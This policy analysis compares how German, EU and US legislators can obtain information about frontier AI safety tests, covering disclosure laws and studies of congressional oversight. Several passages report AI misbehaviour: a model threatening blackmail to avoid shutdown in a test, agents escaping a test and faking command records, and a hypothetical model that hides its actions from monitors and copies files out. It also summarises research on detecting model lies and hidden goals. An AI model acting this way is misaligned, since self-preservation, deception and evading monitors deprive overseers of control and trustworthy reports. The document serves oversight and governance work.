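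Before refusing a sensitive question, the government should consider answering it in confidence. It can leave the sensitive part out of the published reply and deposit it in the Bundestag's office for classified documents, where members can read it but may not repeat it in public. In 2024 the government kept details of the intelligence services' use of AI out of a public reply, citing the welfare of the state, according to Verlagshaus Jaumann's *Bundesregierung nutzt immer häufiger Künstliche Intelligenz*. Like a member of Congress after a classified briefing, a Bundestag member who reads a secret answer cannot share it with an outside expert, but the Bundestag member chose the questions and has the answers in writing.

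### What the government disclosed about frontier models

In July 2025 nine members of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest opposition party, submitted 30 questions about AI systems that act on their own. *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung* (Jünger, Rupp et al., 2025) begins by describing a test of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model. The model had threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down, reportedly in 84% of runs. The members asked whether the government had information about the test.

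The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025) replied 12 days after the Bundestag printed the questions. It had no further information on the test. It said that it generally learned about such models from various sources, including the International AI Safety Report, a public review of the research, and that the Commission's AI Office was responsible for supervising them. The members could have learned more from the model's system card, in which Anthropic had described the test two months earlier.

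The government answered several other questions, about supervision, by pointing to a draft law that ministries were still discussing. It disclosed spending about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethical AI, on top of €50 million a year for five university AI centres. Members could use these figures to argue for a bigger budget, but learned nothing from them about any model's safety.

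The Constitutional Court would probably not have required the government to say more about the Claude test. The government owns Deutsche Bahn and can ask its managers for information. It has no such control over Anthropic, and EU law makes the European Commission responsible for supervising these models.

By October 2026 the AfD was asking more specific questions. The Bundestag's *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026) describes its questions about the tasks of Germany's new AI institute. The Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) covers its questions about Mythos and its ability to find software flaws quickly. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), published on 27 October, reports a mostly general government answer on AI safety. The government said it saw a need for more research,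 was building up its ability to assess advanced models and supported common safety standards.

mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which summarises two government answers from that month, contains more detail. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency, had examined the Hugging Face incident. It was also in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model itself. The government did not plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI.

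The admission that the BSI had not tested Mythos is useful because it shows members that the government was relying on other people's accounts of the model. The British minister refused to give such a plain answer in January. The contact with Anthropic was already known. Citing a Politico survey of eight European cybersecurity agencies, heise's *Anthropic* had reported that only the BSI was in touch with the company and that the two had so far only talked. The AfD could now ask what the BSI had found out about the Hugging Face attack and which documents it had used, and the government would need a constitutional reason to refuse to answer.

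Germany has only recently begun to build its own testing capacity. In June, the digital industry association Bitkom complained in its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) that the government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models can do. The institute, AISI Deutschland, started work at the end of August with the BSI and the Federal Network Agency at its core, according to dpa's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. It still had no director in late September, according to dpa's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*. If the institute gains access to models before release, interpellations should become much more informative, because the government would have its own test results.

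### The German committee of inquiry

A committee of inquiry could look for records the government does not have. Under Article 44 of the Basic Law, the Bundestag must set one up if a quarter of its members ask. The majority gets most of the seats on the committee, but a quarter of the committee's members can insist that it call a particular witness or request a particular document, as long as the evidence is lawful and obtainable.

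These committees can compel evidence. The government must hand over relevant files, subject to limits similar to those on interpellations. A witness who fails to appear risks a fine of up to €10,000, and a judge at the Federal Court of Justice can order up to six months' detention for refusing to testify without a legal excuse. The judge can also order the search and seizure of documents held by private parties. A quarter of the committee's members can apply for detention or seizure even if the majority opposes it, and minorities in Congress and the House of Commons have no comparable power.

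A committee of inquiry can investigate private companies when there is enough public interest. In a 1987 case about Neue Heimat, a housing company owned by trade unions, the Constitutional Court accepted that a committee could have a private company's records seized. A committee on AI could examine how the government had prepared for dangerous models and what developers had told it. But the committee's powers apply only within Germany. It could summon staff from a developer's German office, but they are unlikely to have the test logs, which are presumably in the United States.

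Getting the votes is also difficult. The required quarter of the Bundestag is 158 members. The AfD won 152 seats in 2025, and the other parties refuse to cooperate with it. The Greens and the Left won 149 between them, so they would need nine more members. When an earlier election left the opposition well short of a quarter, the Bundestag lowered the threshold to 120 for that term, but only because the governing parties agreed.

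No group appears to have proposed an inquiry into AI testing. The Greens instead introduced a motion that the Bundestag first debated on 13 November. According to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), they want the government to turn the German institute into an independent testing body and ensure that serious incidents are investigated and the findings published. The motion went to committee and can pass only with votes from the governing parties.

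### Questions and inquiries in the European Parliament

The European Parliament has no permanent governing coalition, so members can be in the majority on one vote and the minority on the next. Any member can send the Commission up to 20 written questions in three months, and the EU treaties require it to reply. The Commission has six weeks to answer an ordinary question and three to answer a priority one. The answers are public but often late and brief. A member who gets a vague answer can ask again or complain publicly, but has no practical way to get a better one through the courts.

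The Parliament's committees of inquiry are much weaker than the Bundestag's. A quarter of the members, 180 of 720, can request one, but the whole Parliament then votes on whether to set it up. Only the largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, won enough seats in 2024 to make the request alone. These committees investigate breaches of EU law or maladministration by public bodies that apply it. A committee could therefore examine how well the AI Office supervises developers, but it could not investigate OpenAI itself. It also cannot punish witnesses who fail to appear. In 2022 the Polish government refused to meet members investigating the use of Pegasus spyware.

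Members can also request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives them the same rights as any other EU citizen. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take 15 more. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, then go to the European Ombudsman or the EU's General Court. The Commission can refuse in order to protect public security, commercial interests or an investigation. For commercial interests and investigations, it has to release the document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The EU courts have let the Commission presume that the files of some types of open investigation are confidential, and it would probably argue the same for an AI investigation.

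Members can wait years for a ruling on access to documents, even when they have a good case and the public interest is obvious, as happened with the Covid-19 vaccine contracts. In January 2021 the Commission let members read one redacted contract in a secure room for less than an hour. Several Green members requested the contracts under the regulation, received heavily redacted versions and sued. In July 2024, more than three years after the request, the General Court ruled that the Commission had not properly justified some of the redactions.

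### What developers must give the AI Office

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 calculations, which covers the leading frontier models. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta declined, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

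| What the developer provides | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the threshold | Within two weeks | The Commission's list of such models |
| Technical documentation, including evaluation methods and results | When the AI Office asks for it | Nothing, apart from a separate summary of the training data |
| Safety framework, under the code | Within five business days of confirming it | A summary, if one is needed to limit risks |
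| Model report, under the code | Normally before release | A summary, if one is needed to limit risks |
| Report of a serious incident | Under the code, within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |
| Reply to a formal request | By the Commission's deadline | Nothing |

The model report is the most interesting of these for a legislator. It should explain why the developer considers the model safe enough to release, and the AI Office receives it without the redactions allowed in a public summary. For each relevant evaluation, the report should include at least five randomly chosen examples of test inputs and the model's outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples are too few to check a score, but they are underlying records that the developer is not supposed to hand-pick.

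If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test a model itself. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including binding requests for information, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. Before that, it depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos.

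Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, as well as inspections, investigations and public security. It contains no exception for members of Parliament. Under Parliament's agreement with the Commission, a committee can request confidential information and read it under security rules, but a member acting alone cannot.

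Under Article 78, the Commission could still say, without revealing a trade secret, how many incident reports it has received, which developers sent their model reports late and whether it has asked for extra test samples. A member could ask for this information in a written question each year and compare the answers.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked frontier developers, which it did not name, about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

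In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company had received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

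The Commission has confirmed little of this publicly. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, a Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their annual worldwide sales.

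Developers may argue that the EU AI Act does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the main model involved was never released and the Act exempts much research done before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not cover testing as such, but said they apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and if a court sided with them, the AI Office might lose its right to demand records about unreleased models, which are often the ones developers test most aggressively.

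No member of the European Parliament appears to have publicly asked to see the replies. The replies are less than two weeks old, so a request may still come. The Commission would probably refuse to publish them while it is deciding whether to open proceedings. A committee would have a better chance if it asked to read them in confidence, or asked for a list of the Commission's questions, which would contain few of the companies' secrets.

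### German questions and American letters

A legal right to an answer helps when the government has the information. The German government disclosed that the BSI had not tested Mythos, while the letters from members of Congress about US government testing seem to have received no public reply.

When only the developer has the information, a letter from American legislators can obtain more of it than an interpellation can. No interpellation has produced anything as detailed as Anthropic's August reply to House Democrats, although OpenAI's reply shows how much the level of detail depends on the company.

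The Commission's requests combine the advantages of both, because they go to the company, which must answer truthfully. They also overlap with questions Greg Casar was still asking OpenAI in September, such as how often its models had reached the internet without authorisation. The Commission may now have that figure. If so, a foreign regulator knows more about an American company's safety failures than the members of Congress who asked first, and the European Parliament, which helped write the law, does not have the figure either.

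German members might be able to obtain some of this information from the federal government. In its 2025 reply, the government said that the AI Office reports to the member states on unforeseen risks from general-purpose models. The government must also keep the Bundestag informed about EU affairs, so an opposition group could ask what the AI Office has told it about the two companies. The government would probably cite the secrecy rule in Article 78 of the AI Act, which also binds national authorities. The Constitutional Court has held that an ordinary secrecy law is not enough to justify a refusal, but it does not seem to have decided whether the same applies to a secrecy rule in the AI Act.

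## Laws that require developers to disclose evaluations

A disclosure law makes developers report on their safety evaluations whether or not a legislator asks. The information arrives on a schedule, and an uninterested committee chair cannot delay it. Minority members should therefore benefit more than other legislators. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, but most of what developers file under it stays with the Commission.

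The drawback of these laws is that legislators have to decide years ahead what they will want to know. A senator can reply to a company's vague letter and ask for more, but once a company has filed everything the law requires, it does not have to explain further. Much of what legislators learn therefore depends on the law's definitions and deadlines.

### What California's SB 53 makes public

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the heaviest duties.

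A large developer has to publish a safety framework explaining how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models it uses internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons is the kind of change that would require a justification.

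California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report, so the law mostly requires what the leading developers were already doing. Developers can still withhold their logs, prompts and scoring rules.

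A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A developer can leave tests of lesser harms out of its report.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. No state official routinely checks the redactions, but the attorney general could subpoena the originals in an investigation.

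SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has not answered Greg Casar's question about how it had rated the models in the July tests, and the answer could bear on whether it broke this law. If the Preparedness Framework is part of what OpenAI published under SB 53, running those models without the required safeguards could have been a violation. But only the attorney general can sue, and a legislator who suspects a violation has no special right to the evidence.

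### What SB 53 keeps confidential

Developers also send two other kinds of document to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

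SB 53 exempts these documents from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may forward incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but they don't have to, and the law gives individual members no right to request the reports. The forwarding provision doesn't cover the summaries about internal use, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. Those summaries may be the most valuable to a legislator, because they can cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

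Starting in January 2027, the Legislature will get an annual, anonymised and aggregated report on incidents. The attorney general must produce a similar report on whistleblowers. Because so few companies file, officials will find it hard to describe an incident in detail without identifying the company, so they may well keep the reports vague.

The first report could also be very short. Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, as does a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Goyal and colleagues state that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. They still described the definition as current law in late November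 2026, so California does not seem to have widened it after the attack.

Their reading is probably right, but one could argue against it because some of OpenAI's agents faked their command records during a test of hacking ability, which was not designed to provoke deception. A lawyer would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides that the risk did not materially increase, the state may never learn that the question arose.

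Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list state legislators, but an older California law protects employees who testify at a public body's hearing or inquiry if they reasonably believe their testimony discloses a violation of the law. Since a developer that breaks its published framework now violates the law, an employee could probably testify about it to a legislative committee and keep that protection. A minority member would still need the majority to hold the hearing.

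### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to replace much of the text with wording close to that of California's law. The agreed version dropped the original bill's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

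New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework, as California does. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will publish an annual report and can write further rules.

As in California, individual legislators have no right to read the incident reports. The main advantage for legislators is that New York will have officials whose job is to understand these documents, in a department used to examining companies' confidential records. Legislators can question these officials at budget hearings. If the first reports are uninformative, the office may also be able to ask developers for more detail without a new law.

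Neither state requires an independent audit. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock et al.).

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As introduced in July, the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) borrows much of SB 53 and adds two kinds of outside review.

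Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Companies with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, since a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

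At least every six months, the assessor would send a full report to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company could not soften it before the government saw it. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The Under Secretary would review any redaction that the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought too broad. Members of Congress could not request a review.

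The bill would require developers to report incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident is much wider than California's because it includes any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. Congress would receive only an anonymised annual report, the first by January 2028.

Congress would learn far more if the government intervened. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Within three days, the Secretary would have to send the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and both chambers' Judiciary committees. The documents would be unclassified as far as practical, with a classified annex if necessary.

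Congress had no such procedure in June, when the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Five Democratic senators were still asking about the legal basis in August. Under the bill, majority and minority members of the four committees would have received the department's reasons within days. However, the procedure applies only to imminent catastrophic risks, so the department could avoid it by justifying a restriction on other grounds. In June, the department cited national security and then a jailbreak.

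The bill would also help members indirectly by giving a federal agency the assessors' full reports. The bill exempts those reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but that would not stop a congressional committee from demanding them. A ranking member could ask GAO to review them, and small groups of members could request them under section 2954. The department might refuse, but it would have a legal duty to answer.

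An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill has none. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the federal bill penalises false statements only in specific filings, such as transparency reports and the follow-up reports that the largest developers would send the department after each assessment. For transparency reports, the penalty applies only if the developer made the false statement knowingly.

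### Prospects for the FRONTIER Act

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July and has had no recorded action since. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors are already rewriting it.

Lawmakers are mainly changing how the federal bill affects state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general could opt to receive the federal reports, but state legislators could lose the reports they are about to start receiving. On 19 November, Democratic co-sponsor Lori Trahan released a summary of a new version that would allow stronger state laws to remain in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text is not yet public.

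The bill's bipartisan sponsorship will help it in the Senate, where ending debate takes 60 votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majority at 56 seats, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump could still veto the bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Republican state legislator from Utah and a privacy advocate, speaking on a panel on 1 December, both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

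Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has a plan that calls for enforceable government safety standards, mandatory incident reporting and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review. An audit before release would be more useful to legislators than one that arrives up to six months later, when millions of people may already be using the model.

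### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models itself. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department needed, including the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A company that refused could not release its model and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

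Government testers with access to a model's weights could rerun the developer's evaluations and try new ones, which no one reading an audit report can do. Each developer would get a formal report on its own results. Congress would get an analysis of the results across developers, with recommendations for permanent oversight. The first analysis would be due within about a year of the bill becoming law, and others would follow annually.

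Much of the testing would be classified, so members could receive information they can't discuss or have checked, as in the closed briefings. The department would also answer to the president. If an administration delayed or toned down an unwelcome finding, the bill would give minority members no independent way to find out.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and does not appear to have advanced. It will lapse on 3 January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

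| Measure | What the public would see | What goes to officials | What legislators get beyond the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks; a report on each new model | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries on internal use | Individual incident and whistleblower reports, if officials choose to forward them |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours | No individual right to incident reports |
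| FRONTIER Act, July text | The same, plus redacted audits and assessments | Incident reports within 72 hours; full assessments | Prompt notice of emergency orders, for four committees |
| S. 2938 | No regular publication of results | The government's own test results | A yearly analysis of the results |

### Whether to publish independent reviews

Developers are becoming more willing to give outside evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues report that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It is less clear how much of the findings others will see, since a developer could publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report.

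Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not acted on. The evaluator would have the final say over the text, and the company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive material. The company would then publish its own plan for responding. Legislators might find the outstanding recommendations most useful, because they could ask about them at the next hearing.

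Developers worry about lawsuits, as they do with other disclosures, but the risk to trade secrets is greater here because evaluators working inside a company may see material unrelated to their review. SB 53 cites public safety as a reason to keep incident reports confidential, since disclosure could compromise the response to an incident.

Confidentiality may also make reports more honest. American aviation has long had a system that accepts confidential reports of near misses and removes identifying details, on the theory that pilots will otherwise keep quiet. This is a good argument for protecting early reports of small failures, but a weaker one for protecting reports of serious failures, since federal investigators publish detailed reports on plane crashes that name the airline.

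Critics reply that secrecy has left legislators dependent on the companies. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, twenty organisations wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter asked for mandatory, independent and transparent audits. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed it.

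Many of the companies' concerns have practical solutions. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before working for a competitor. Legal exposure is harder to address, because a report that helps a legislator will often help a plaintiff too. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, but not the developers they assess.

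Under the bill's compromise, a public summary with a redacted report, the amount disclosed would depend largely on how strictly the Under Secretary policed redactions. In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for other improvements.

Publishing a review also doesn't help much if the review is poor. At the December panel, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia raised the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would ban payments that depend on the result, but companies would still choose their auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures. That need applies to unpublished audits too.

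### How much access auditors need

An audit that finds no problem is weak evidence if the auditor could not have detected one. Goyal and colleagues tested how well lying can be detected in four openly available language models, including versions of Llama and Gemma. They trained small neural networks to tell a model's lies from its honest answers, first using only the text and then adding progressively more of the model's internal calculations.

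Access to a single layer of those calculations produced most of the improvement, and access to deeper layers added little. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the training data, but more computing power did. A developer that refuses to give auditors access to a whole model might therefore be able to offer them one layer and more computing power instead. However, the researchers could train their networks on answers they knew were lies, and an auditor examining a new frontier model would often not know which answers were lies.

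Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot show that it has no hidden goal, because a model that conceals such a goal during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. They cite an experiment in which a method that reads a model's internal calculations caught at least 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators usually lack the access to a model's internals that this method requires.

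Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 did leave out independent verification, but it includes civil penalties, which they list as dropped.

The FRONTIER Act would entitle auditors and assessors to the materials, systems and staff "reasonably necessary" for their work. It does not specify whether this includes a model's internal calculations, so developers and assessors would probably argue about it. The assessor would have to describe any significant limits on access in the report. Legislators may want to read that description first, since it would show which conclusions the assessor could check.

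### One test failure under two laws

Suppose a large developer is running a routine coding test on an unreleased model on 1 March. The model hides its actions from the company's monitors and copies confidential files to an outside server. Staff notice the same day and shut the model down, and nobody is hurt. The company's licensed assessor last reported at the end of February. The table shows what would happen under SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, assuming the federal rules are fully in force.

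| Date | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | No report due yet | The company reports a loss of control to the Commerce Department |
| 13 March | No further step | Four committees have the government's reasons, if it issued an emergency order on 10 March |
| 16 March | The company reports to the Office of Emergency Services, if it judges the failure a critical safety incident | No further step |
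| End of March | The office receives a confidential summary of internal risks | The department receives a similar summary |
| End of August | No further step | The assessor's next regular report is due |
| End of September | No further step | The company publishes a redacted copy |
| 1 January | The Legislature receives an anonymised report | Congress receives an anonymised report |

A Republican in the California Legislature, where Democrats hold large majorities, would probably learn nothing before January. Even then, the legislator would learn of the failure only if the company had reported it, and the company could reasonably argue that it did not have to because the failure had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The company would have to publish a transparency report only if it later released the model. That report would have to summarise the company's risk assessments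 and might mention the failure.

A ranking member on House Energy and Commerce would be better informed. If the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order, the member would know within two weeks of the failure which company and model were involved and why the government acted. But the failure might not justify an order, because staff had already shut the model down.

Without an order, the member would probably have to wait for the redacted report at the end of September. The assessor might well have sent the department a special report in March, since the failure cast doubt on the assessor's February findings, but the bill does not require the company to publish special reports. The September report would name the company and describe any serious weakness the assessor had found. The member could then ask GAO to compare that report with the full version at the Commerce Department, and ask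 the company why nobody in Congress had heard about the failure for almost seven months.

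## What studies of legislatures show about scrutiny and display

Political scientists have long studied whether legislators ask questions to learn something or to be noticed. Most of this research covers Congress and the federal agencies it oversees. Agencies have more reason than AI developers to answer Congress, so members can probably learn less from a developer than this research suggests.

### The two arguments

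The argument that minority oversight is mainly display starts from the minority's weak powers. A member who cannot pass a bill or issue a subpoena has little use for an obscure technical fact, but a sharp exchange on camera may win votes. Most members also lack staff who could read a test log and use it to write a better question.

Defenders of minority oversight reply that publicity can force disclosure, because an agency or company may release material to protect its reputation. Questions and answers also create a lasting public record. And minorities often become majorities, which gives them the power to pursue matters they could previously only ask about.

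Researchers can test most of these claims, at least in part.

| Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The minority has weak powers | Members grandstand more after losing the majority, and agencies answer the majority first |
| Publicity wins votes | Voters reward grandstanding, and hostile questions contain less information |
| Members lack technical staff | Committees that lose expert advisers hear from fewer experts |
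| Publicity forces disclosure | Public investigations hurt their targets, which then change their behaviour |
| Questions fix a public record | Later investigators use old answers |
| Minorities become majorities | New majorities pursue subjects they raised in opposition |

### Grandstanding in House hearings

*When Do Politicians Grandstand?* examines whether members with less power grandstand more. Park analysed about a million statements by members at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. Park defined grandstanding as praising or denouncing someone, taking a position on a policy, or asking a question meant to embarrass a witness. Online workers compared 3,000 sample paragraphs in pairs and chose the one in each pair that sounded more like grandstanding. Park used their choices to train a model that scored every statement from 0 to 100.

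Park then compared each member's average score across Congresses. When the president's party did not control the House, a member scored 0.6 points higher in the minority than in the majority. When the president's party did control it, as in 2025 and 2026, the gap was 1.3 points. A member's score typically varied by about 4.3 points between Congresses, so losing the majority made a modest difference.

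Chairing a committee had a larger effect, with chairs' statements scoring about 4.4 points lower than other members'. Ranking members' statements scored 0.9 points lower, which almost cancels out the average effect of being in the minority, so a ranking member seems to grandstand about as much as an ordinary majority member. This fits the argument about weak powers, since ranking members have powers that other minority members lack, such as getting GAO to start a study.

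However, Park's score cannot show that minority questioning is *mainly* display, because it ranks statements against one another and does not measure what share of them are grandstanding.

Members also appear to gain votes from grandstanding. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, linked the same scores to election results. A member whose score rose by one point won about 0.07 percentage points more of the vote at the next election. The extra grandstanding that comes with being in the minority would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. A member whose score rose by 10 points, a drastic change in style, could expect to gain 0.7 percentage points.

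The gain from grandstanding was largest at hearings where many members spoke, and it became a loss at hearings where the fewest spoke. Effective lawmakers received more money from political action committees, which raise and distribute campaign donations, but won no more votes. Park describes the results as correlational, so something else may explain why members who grandstand more also do better.

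### Whether hostile questions contain less information

Hostile questioning can still be informative. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande (2023) recruited ten people who had worked on congressional oversight to compare 183 rounds of questioning from 2007 to 2010. These experts judged how much each member presented or requested facts and, separately, how hard the member tried to make the witness uncomfortable. More confrontational rounds tended to contain slightly more information, with a correlation of 0.14.

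Undergraduates who did the same task saw the two qualities as near opposites (a correlation of −0.92). Research assistants also missed some of the facts in hostile questions. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, questioned the former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan about the financial crisis and quoted warnings that Greenspan had not acted on. The experts rated this exchange about average for information, but the assistants rated it far below average.

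Park's measure relied on online workers and put grandstanding and fact-finding at opposite ends of one scale. This is a problem because some of the statements that Park's model scored as grandstanding may have contained useful facts.

The experts' ratings give the display argument some support. Minority members' questions contained less information than majority members' questions, by a bit under half a standard deviation, and were no more confrontational. But the estimate is imprecise, and because Republicans were in the minority throughout the period, the difference may reflect party more than minority status.

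Eldes and colleagues studied members' questions but not witnesses' answers. They also left out hearings without a government witness, a rule that would have excluded the Senate's September hearing on the Hugging Face attack.

### Witnesses and expert staff

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, classified 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. About 25% were government officials, 9% came from corporations and 8% from universities and think tanks. Ban, Park and You also measured how often witnesses at House hearings used analytical words. Officials and researchers used the most, and private citizens and religious groups used the fewest. In a typical testimony of 1,900 words, officials used about 32 more analytical words than private citizens did.

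Vocabulary is only a rough guide to information. A developer's executive could describe a safety framework in highly analytical language and disclose nothing new.

Committees invited relatively more officials, researchers and companies when they were exploring a subject, and more unions and trade associations when they were considering a particular bill. Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) report in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* that members grandstand more at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions. Before it takes up a bill, a committee that wants to learn about safety testing might therefore learn most from a hearing on how the government should test models. A hearing on the problem of rogue agents is more likely to produce grandstanding.

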